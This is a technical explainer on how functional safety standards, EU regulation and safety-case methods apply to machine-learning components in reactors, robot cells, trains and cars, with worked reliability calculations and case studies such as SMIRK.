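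| Technology class | Position in the draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|
| I | IEC 61508 applies |
| II | IEC 61508 applies together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Not included |

The corresponding clause in BSI's draft of Part 3, which covers software, mentions Classes II and III, but the sentence breaks off before specifying what applies to them.

According to a note in the Part 1 draft, engineers can apply a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor that runs a Class III network. The rating would cover faults in the processor but not the network's failure to recognise a person in steam.

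The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function needs and the systematic capability of each element, meaning how well its development guards against design errors. Systematic capability is difficult to achieve for a learned component. Redundant processors can reduce the effect of random faults, but two copies of the same network make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

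According to IEC's entry for Part 3, the revision also clarifies the requirements for formal methods throughout software development and refers to a 2024 specification on them. This should help an engineer present the proof of a shield or control program. Part 3 has a new annex on "data driven systems", but the annex's section titles in IEC's 2025 voting draft concern systems that users configure with data, not networks trained on data.

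### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 will add

TS 22440 is a technical specification, which, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. A joint ISO and IEC group of specialists in AI and in functional safety is writing it in three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1's scope as terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. Part 2 contains guidance, with specific details on machine learning, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 contains examples of application.

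All three parts of TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Engineers are to use the requirements alongside existing functional safety standards, so TS 22440 will not replace IEC 61508.

The specification appears unfinished. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC 61508 is published first, its route for Class II software will depend on requirements that are not yet final.

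Once the specification exists, certification bodies may treat it as a requirement in practice, despite its status. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect this for technical reports and specifications, and recommend that developers select the relevant parts as a "profile" for each product.

### A learned controller behind a conventional trip

If the learned controller sets the reactor's cooling valve and a conventional trip opens the emergency cooling, the controller is at usage level C. It is outside the safety function but changes how often the trip has to act, which is the example TR 5469 gives for this level.

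The trip stays in low-demand mode only if demands from all causes total no more than one a year. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 keeps separate definitions for low-demand and high-demand modes. If pump failures and similar faults cause one demand every two years and the learned controller adds one every 16 months, the total is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 a year. Adding the controller therefore moves the trip into high-demand mode, although neither source would do so alone.

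The trip can lose a SIL as a result, with no change to its hardware. Suppose it develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate of $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and technicians test it every $\tau = 8{,}760$ hours, or once a year. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that the trip fails on a random demand is about

$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{2 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0088$$

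This is within the SIL 2 band for low-demand mode. In high-demand mode, the measure is the failure rate itself, and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour is only in the SIL 1 band.

The lower grade reflects a real increase in risk. The reactor would overheat about once in 1,100 years with one demand every ten years, but about once in 60 years with one demand a month, because a demand would then nearly always occur before technicians found a hidden fault. Testing twice as often would halve the risk when demands are rare but make little difference when they are monthly.

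To keep this trip in low-demand mode, the operator has to show that the controller causes no more than half a demand a year. Showing this with 95% confidence takes six plant-years without such a demand, by the rule of three. A single plant that retrains its controller every month can never collect this evidence for any one version, so it would be safer to design the trip for high-demand mode from the start.

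If the network is Class III for this job, TR 5469's table contains no set of requirements for it, even though a conventional trip protects the plant. An engineer could argue that the network is Class II here because avoiding frequent trips is a modest property that can be tested against plant logs.

Another reply would be to design the trip as if the controller demanded it constantly and argue for level D, because extra demands could not then weaken the safety case. TR 5469 does not discuss this argument. An assessor might reject it if the controller could damage the trip in other ways, for example by wearing out a valve that both use.

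### A learned sensor inside the safety function

A camera classifier that detects people and stops the robot arm is at level A1. If it only checks the light curtain for faults and a person decides what to do, it is at A2. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can also depend on how much the safety function relies on that check.

The stop program may be Class I, with a complete proof, but the safety function still needs the classifier to supply the value of "person in zone". For the whole function to qualify, engineers need a way to show that the classifier detects people reliably enough. TR 5469 suggests deriving an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system.

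With 20 entries a day and one in 1,000 missed, as in the earlier example, the classifier fails dangerously about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ times an hour, more than 80 times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. To reach that limit, it can miss at most one entry in about 83,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 250,000 entries without a miss, or 34 years in one cell. Testing with recorded or staged entries would be quicker, but they would have to represent the clothing, postures, lighting and steam in the real cell.

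Even a successful test would not be enough to establish the SIL, because engineers also have to justify the classifier's systematic capability. If they can identify methods for doing so, the classifier is Class II, and TS 22440 should eventually provide requirements for it. Otherwise it is Class III, and the draft of IEC 61508 gives them no way to use it in this role.

The designer can avoid the problem by keeping the light curtain and using the camera as an extra. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The factory may have bought the camera so that people could work closer to the moving arm, but it cannot use an extra camera to justify the shorter distance, because the camera's failure would then be critical again.

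### A language model that writes safety code

A language model that writes the reactor's trip program fits best at level B1, because engineers use it only during development and the finished program acts automatically. The model would be hard to place in any class other than III, but the program it writes is ordinary code that people can read and test.

The rules for software tools are therefore as important as the classification. IEC (2010) sets requirements for tools such as design aids, translators and debuggers. It puts a tool in class T3 if its output contributes to the running program, so any tool that writes code is in this class. Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool works as specified, or measures that control the failures its errors could cause. A language model has no complete specification to check it against, so in practice engineers who use one need those measures.

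The third edition goes further. Part 3 gains Annex H, a binding annex on confidence in tools, and Part 4 defines three tool impact classes. The contents list of IEC's 2025 voting draft shows what Annex H covers, including how engineers classify a tool in the context of its use, manage its versions, document its problems and use its history as evidence. Several of these topics would be awkward for a language model:

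| Topic in Annex H | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| Configuration management | A supplier may change a hosted model without changing its name |
| Avoiding systematic faults in the tool's development | The plant's engineers cannot inspect how the supplier trained it |
| Confidence from usage history | Success with an earlier version is weak evidence about a new one |
| Required evidence | The same request can produce different programs |

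Checking the output avoids most of these difficulties. The draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct from indirect verification of a tool's output. Direct verification does not depend on any other software tool, as when an engineer reviews the program line by line. Indirect verification depends on at least one other tool, or takes place after engineers integrate the output with the rest of the system.

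Using a model checker to prove that an AI-written program obeys the cooling rule would be indirect verification. Safety would then depend partly on the checker, so engineers would have to justify confidence in it. They would have less software to trust if the checker produced a proof that a small independent program could check.

If the language model also turns the engineer's request into logic, it is a tool for writing specifications as well as code, and its translation needs a separate review.

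### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

Manufacturers of these machines have to involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments, even if they follow every relevant standard. The notified body examines the design or approves the manufacturer's quality system. Manufacturers of many other machines can assess their own products.

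The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a classifier that keeps learning in the robot cell. It is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trained and then froze, because that classifier's behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. If frozen networks are exempt, the strictest procedure would not apply to most of the learned sensors that TR 5469 would allow in a safety function, because TR 5469 rules out learning in service at level A1. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before assuming that a frozen classifier is exempt.

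A learned controller backed by a conventional trip does not ensure a safety function, so it does not need this assessment on that ground. A program written by a language model does not need it on that ground either, if the program contains no learned component. The manufacturer still has to show that the machine meets the general safety requirements.

Those requirements include rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

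A shield suits the rule on movement well. Engineers can write the movement space as a formal constraint on joint positions, which the robot measures directly, and prove that no command takes the arm outside it. The "defined task" is much harder to express as a formula.

The records could help show which safeguard prevented an accident, something service histories rarely do. However, their legal purpose is to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. The Regulation does not make them public, so outside researchers may learn no more than they do now.

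### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. The Act also classes some infrastructure systems as high-risk even if they don't meet these conditions. Myklebust and colleagues cite AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

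The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the requirements for these systems, largely because the supporting standards were late.

| High-risk AI system | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in listed infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

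Under the agreement negotiators reached in May 2026, machinery would also leave the Act's direct scope, and the Commission would add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. A robot manufacturer's duties will therefore depend heavily on how the Commission writes them. The reactor is different because pressure equipment has its own EU law. A learned sensor inside the trip that protects the vessel could be high-risk under the Act from August 2028.

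The Act defines a safety component more broadly than IEC 61508 defines a safety function. The Act's original text includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller might count as a safety component even though it performs no safety function, unless the manufacturer can show that the trip prevents the controller's failures from causing danger.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It has no counterpart to the SIL table, so it sets no limit on how often a classifier may miss a person. European standards are supposed to supply this detail. Myklebust and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU has listed for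 that purpose. A technical report or specification does not have this legal effect by itself.

The human oversight requirement includes a way to stop the system in a safe state. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose separating the withdrawal of a robot's authority from its physical stop. An arm holding someone against a fixture could then lose permission to continue its task but still carry out an approved release movement. Their paper comes from a company and reports no trial of the idea.

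### Process plants, robots, railways and aircraft

Process plants normally follow IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to their safety systems. The IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) sells still date from 2016 to 2020, all older than TR 5469. Myklebust and colleagues expect plants to use AI in safety functions only in rare cases. They see more immediate uses in finding conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses, classifying equipment failures, and converting written safety requirements into machine-readable form.

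If a plant does put AI inside a safety function, they want its safety lifecycle to include extra steps for preparing data, training, watching for drift and deciding when to retrain. They say existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps. They also recommend a human supervisor supported by a separate monitoring component. A person can reasonably approve a retrained model, but could not replace an automatic trip in a reactor that leaves only seconds to respond.

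The main standards for industrial robots are ISO 10218 and its American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which Mattalian (2026) covers in *Q&A*. They attach requirements to particular safety functions, such as a protective stop or a limit on speed near people. This makes it easier to pair a learned motion planner with a conventional stop than to trigger the stop with a learned detector. *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (Automation World, 2026) reports a new standard for users on operating mobile robots safely from day to day.

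Railways are taking a cautious approach to AI in software development. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft that focuses on software that is not safety-critical and on help with development. Its examples include organising requirements, choosing which tests to run first and looking for errors. Using a language model to write a trip program would go well beyond these uses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how work is divided between people and the AI. As Myklebust and colleagues summarise its 2020 roadmap, level 1 AI assists people, level 2 AI works with them and level 3 AI operates autonomously. The usage levels in TR 5469 concern the path to a safety function, so an engineer cannot convert a level on one scale into a level on the other. By analogy, the reactor's controller would be at EASA's highest level because it sets the valve without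 a person, but only at level C in TR 5469 because a separate trip protects the plant.

### Questions that the standards leave open

No agreed test separates Class II from Class III. The distinction depends on whether methods exist to establish the required properties, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same camera classifier. The class assigned could determine whether the product has any route to compliance under the new IEC 61508.

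There is also no agreed figure for how much a shield reduces the evidence required for a learned component. TR 5469 describes supervisors that work like shields but does not assign them a risk-reduction factor.

The new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change. However, there is no accepted limit on how much retraining can change a model's weights before the system needs a new assessment.

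Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of changes in advance and then measuring how far the system has moved from its certified condition. They acknowledge that no single number measures this distance. Their proposal is more helpful for changes in the system's surroundings. If a robot cell becomes steamier while its classifier stays the same, they would require a new certification or a revised description of where the robot may operate.

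Standards also offer little help with reasoning shortcuts. TR 5469 says that explanations of a network's internal values can help reviewers, but that explaining its middle layers does not by itself show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processing elsewhere may invalidate the explanation. TR 5469 sets no threshold for deciding whether a symbol such as "person in zone" has the right meaning.

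According to the IET, developers in Britain can argue for safety from first principles where no recognised good practice exists, and should take a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe. The IET expects developers to use alternative safety arguments where AI methods don't fit conventional standards, but warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

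## Safety cases that combine the evidence

Where no standard fully covers a learned component, its developers need their own argument that the system is safe, in a form an assessor can check. A safety case sets out this argument as a tree, with a claim about the system at the top, such as "the reactor stays at or below 150 °C". The narrower claims beneath it should together imply the top one, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a proof, a test report or a service record.

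### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for every step in the tree to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. Suppose engineers list five causes of overheating and show that each is under control. The reactor could still overheat from a sixth cause. To make the step deductive, the engineers have to add a side claim that the list is complete and support it with evidence such as a hazard analysis.

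The method also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Some show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, as when engineers ran 10 tests but needed 300. Others, such as a log entry of 151 °C, directly contradict a claim. Developers have to refute each defeater, change the system to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt and decide openly whether to accept it.

Evidence counts for little if it would look the same when the claim was false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares $p$, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with $q$, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

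$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Suppose 99% of sound shields would pass an acceptance test, but so would 90% of faulty ones. As evidence that a shield is sound, a pass then scores only 0.05. If only 10% of faulty shields would pass, it scores 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against calculating such scores and prefer rough judgements like "low" or "high", because the benefit comes from asking how a faulty system would have performed.

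AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component's part of the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template argument that developers fill in. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a described environment. This argument depends on the requirements being right, so the safety case for the whole system has to justify them. The guidance focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits the robot cell's camera classifier better than a reactor controller that learned by trial and error.

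### SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The top claim is that SMIRK's pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The evidence consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items.

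When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then tests whether the image resembles the training data. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, and it rejects any image it rebuilds poorly. A small rule engine also rejects physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full power only if the detection passes every check.

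The monitor and rules are meant to prevent needless emergency stops, which the developers consider very hard for a driver to counteract. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses. Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Measure | Required | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
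| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK met all three requirements only with the monitor. Within 80 m, the monitor rejected 307 false detections but also 2,762 correct ones, about nine for each false one. Of the correct detections it rejected, 2,546 were of one figure, a male construction worker. The figures in the training data wore casual or office clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because his work clothes were different. A similar monitor in a factory could reject correct detections of many of the people it is supposed to help protect.

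The safety case also depends on what the system does after a rejection. When SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, even if later images are clear, and leaves the braking to the driver. A robot cell has no driver, so it would have to stop when an image is unfamiliar.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always started braking at the first possible moment. Two still ended in collisions because the pedestrian was too close. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s when it hit them. SMIRK also passed when the encounters were repeated with slightly different speeds and distances. Even if all 50 runs had been a random sample of encounters, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

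The case shows that SMIRK meets its numerical requirements, but not that meeting them would keep pedestrians safe. The 93% threshold came from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than from a limit on how often the car may hit someone. A higher-level requirement calls for SMIRK to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios", which conflicts with allowing it to miss 7% of them. All the evidence comes from a simulator in which every pedestrian has the same radar signature and only scripted objects appear. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

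### A driverless train and a robot arm

The safe.trAIn project aims to build a safety case for a driverless regional train on open railway lines, where a learned component has to detect obstacles. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes supporting the case by showing that known weaknesses of AI are absent. Engineers start with a general concern, such as poor robustness, and break it down into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain. For each condition, they write a pass-or-fail requirement, choose a way to measure it, and improve the system until it passes. These requirements apply to the evidence and do not directly restrict what the train does.

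The project's example component marks the pixels that show railway track. A suitable measure is the overlap score, which divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the real track by the number in either. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000, 900 of them correctly, the score is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. The score does not depend on where the errors are, but if all the missed pixels were at the far end of the track, the train might treat an obstacle there as being beside the track.

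Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that fixed thresholds can create false confidence, and want safety, AI and railway experts to judge the evidence together. Their argument also depends on a side claim that the list of concerns is complete, which is hard to support because they expect the list to grow. Even showing that every listed concern is absent would not establish how often the train would miss an obstacle. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), an earlier paper from the project, describes the safety of driverless trains in complex, open settings as generally unsolved.

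The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed a safety architecture for the technology company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that carries a workpiece to a target while a person enters the shared workspace in various ways. The safety case has to support the claim that the arm completes the task without hitting the person. A planner trained by trial and error chooses the movements. An "AI safety envelope" surrounds it with protective, monitoring and checking measures, which the engineers selected by analysing the planner's risks.

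The institute ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it, but the institute considers the lost productivity acceptable. Its account gives no figures for safety or productivity, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

Even 10,000 scenarios without an accident would support only a claim of at most 3 accidents per 10,000 entries. At 20 entries a day, that is $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ accidents per hour, 25 times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. Any stronger claim would have to rest on the envelope's design. In a study of a learned battery-charge estimator, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for this: a simple monitor can take over all the safety requirements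 only if it can intervene in every failure mode of the learned component. Otherwise, some of the requirements stay with the learned component.

### A safety case for the reactor

The top claim in the safety case is that the reactor's temperature stays at or below 150 °C. The shield and the trip each support this claim, but their limits conflict. The shield described earlier lets the reactor run close to 150 °C, but the trip has to act by about 139 °C to allow for delays, so the plant would trip long before the shield intervened. The engineers could set the trip at 137 °C, in case its thermometer reads 2 °C too low, and rebuild the shield for a limit of 134 °C. The shield's proof would stay the same, with every temperature 16 °C lower.

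| Claim | Status | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the plant model, the shield keeps the temperature at or below 134 °C | Proved | Calculation of the safe set, checked by a separate program | A state in the set from which no permitted valve movement is safe |
| 2. The shield's temperature estimate is never more than 2 °C too low | Tested | Calibration against a reference thermometer, and tests with a stuck sensor | One estimate 2.5 °C too low |
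| 3. The reaction adds at most 3 °C per step | Assumed | Chemical analysis, supported by plant logs | A batch that adds 3.2 °C in one step |
| 4. The installed program and valve act as the shield's model describes | Tested | Tests of the complete controller, and timing of the valve | A valve that sticks or moves too slowly |
| 5. The separate trip keeps the temperature at or below 150 °C on at least 99% of demands | Observed | Service records of the same parts, and yearly tests | More failures than expected, or a power supply shared with the shield |
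| 6. Nobody changes the plant without reviewing claims 1 to 5 | Assumed | A written procedure, and audits of past changes | A new catalyst that nobody reported |

If claims 1 to 4 are all true, the temperature never reaches the trip point. If any of them is false, the plant depends on claim 5. Claim 6 keeps the other evidence relevant as the plant changes. The engineers also need a side claim that the reactor has no other way to overheat. An outside fire or a wrongly filled tank would disprove it.

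Because the trip can fail, the safety case as a whole supports a low rate of overheating rather than none. If there is one demand a year from all causes and the trip fails on 0.88% of demands, as calculated earlier, the reactor exceeds 150 °C about once in 114 years. The plant's owner has to decide whether that is rare enough.

If claim 3 is wrong, both layers of protection could fail. If the emergency cooling can remove only the heat that the shield's model allows for, neither the shield nor the trip will contain a hotter reaction. The engineers should therefore size the emergency cooling for a much larger heat release than the model allows for, and test it separately.

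None of the six claims is that the learned controller makes good decisions. But the controller can make claim 3 false by overcooling the reactor, which lets unreacted material build up. To rule this out, the engineers could add a second rule that stops the feed when the reactor is below a minimum temperature.

### Confirmation bias and unmeasured confidence

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider this bias endemic, and they recommend a countercase, in which someone tries to prove that the safety case's top claim is false. Outside reviewers can also help, but they often arrive late, when changes are expensive.

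SMIRK shows what a countercase might add. Its developers' log of weaknesses lists distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the monitor's poor performance at close range. It omits the construction worker, although the published results include the figures. Someone trying to prove that SMIRK was unsafe would have had good reason to check which pedestrians the monitor rejected. The developers could have overlooked the pattern, so the omission doesn't show that they were biased.

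A search for doubts also depends on the imagination of the people doing it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list defeaters and confirmation bias among the practical problems that Assurance 2.0 has yet to solve. They propose examining each stage of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the reactor, the "materials" heading should prompt someone to ask about a new catalyst. A checklist makes people less likely to overlook such questions, but they can still fill it in carelessly.

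The other main criticism is that a safety case rarely specifies how confident its readers should be. One proposal is to count the defeaters, or doubts about the case, that engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the result is written $x|y$, meaning $x$ of $y$ doubts resolved, but that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all scores 3|3, which looks better than 18|20 from a team that searched harder. The count also gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a stuck thermometer.

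Many safety cases describe confidence in words. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats calculating confidence as a research topic and accepts a judgement such as "adequate" once engineers consider the remaining doubts insignificant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the threshold, and that the case fails if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which presents a logic-based tool for analysing assurance cases, argues that no single measurement can capture confidence.

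Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying a range of numbers, as a compromise, to see how much the conclusion changes. Suppose there is some chance that the reactor's emergency cooling is too small, in which case every demand leads to overheating.

| Chance that the emergency cooling is too small | Overheating, on average |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 114 years |
| 0.1% | Once in 102 years |
| 1% | Once in 53 years |
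| 5% | Once in 17 years |

The table shows that a full-scale test of the emergency cooling would improve the case more than further work on the trip's electronics, even if the engineers cannot say whether the chance is 1% or 5%. They could not have made this comparison if they had described the doubt only as "low".

### Updating the case after a change

A safety case describes the system as it was when engineers collected the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges test results. Engineers had validated the program on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, its success on the old version may be equally likely whether or not it judges results correctly against the new requirements, in which case the evidence score is zero. The same can happen when engineers retrain a network and keep the old test report.

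How much of the safety case has to be renewed after retraining depends largely on the architecture. In SMIRK, a retrained network would need new image tests and simulated encounters, because the main claims are about the network. The reactor has a shield and a trip, so most of its evidence does not depend on the controller.

| Change to the reactor | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still applies |
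|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Number of demands on the trip; protection against overcooling | Shield proof, sensor tests, trip records |
| New catalyst | Heat release; then the shield calculation and the emergency cooling tests | Sensor calibration, if temperatures stay in the tested range |
| New thermometer for the shield | Error bound; the shield calculation if the error is larger | Heat release, trip records |
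| New compiler for the shield program | Tests of the installed program | Shield calculation, heat release, trip records |

Some changes, such as the ageing of a catalyst, happen without anyone deciding to make them. Skoglund and colleagues therefore want systems to be monitored in service to check that the assumptions behind the training data still hold. Chen and colleagues consider AMLAS weak here because it concentrates on development and doesn't fully cover models that adapt during operation. The safe.trAIn project proposes a continuous process that links each round of development to verification and a new safety assessment.

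Eide and Holt also propose a way to decide which failures should count against a system already in service. They would judge a robot by its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average. A single bad measurement would not count until it was confirmed, since otherwise sensor faults would eventually disqualify every robot. If 1 measurement in 1,000 is falsely bad, 3,000 measurements have a 95% chance of including at least one false reading. Once confirmed, a failure would become a compulsory test for every later version. The proposal is untested, but a plant could easily adopt the last part by adding any dangerous command its safeguards block to the next controller's tests.

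### A layered scheme for foundation models

Foundation models are large general-purpose networks, such as language models and models that interpret images. A safety case based mainly on testing such a network would be hard to maintain, because these models are too large for formal verifiers and their possible inputs are almost unlimited. Zheng and colleagues propose a "Foundation Model Assurance Stack" that moves most of the safety argument to the parts of the system around the model.

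The scheme has three kinds of development work and a separate layer that operates at runtime. In the robot cell, it might work as follows:

- **Construction:** a foundation model turns camera images into an explicit record of who and what is in the cell, with positions and uncertainties. It does not command the arm.
- **Testing:** engineers use the terms in that record to generate scenarios, such as a person kneeling behind a pallet in steam, and look for failures.
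- **Verification:** formal tools check the contracts between components and turn the verified rules into monitors and limits on the arm.
- **Runtime:** a Simplex architecture applies these monitors and limits while the arm moves.

Engineers use results from each part of the safety case in the others. If a test finds a person missing from the record, they have to revise the contract that guaranteed the person's inclusion and repeat any proof that relied on it. Testers can use a formal limit on the distance between person and arm to choose which situations to try. Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers give each contract a version number and update it together with the model, its training data and its operating conditions, so that an assessor can see which evidence belongs to which version.

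The scheme is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence among its open problems. This is difficult for the reactor because the shield's proof assumes that the error bound never fails. With one reading a second, a bound that holds for 99.99% of readings fails about nine times a day. To combine the bound with the proof, engineers would have to show that the shield's stored predictions can stand in for each bad reading, or count the bad readings they cannot replace as possible demands on the trip.
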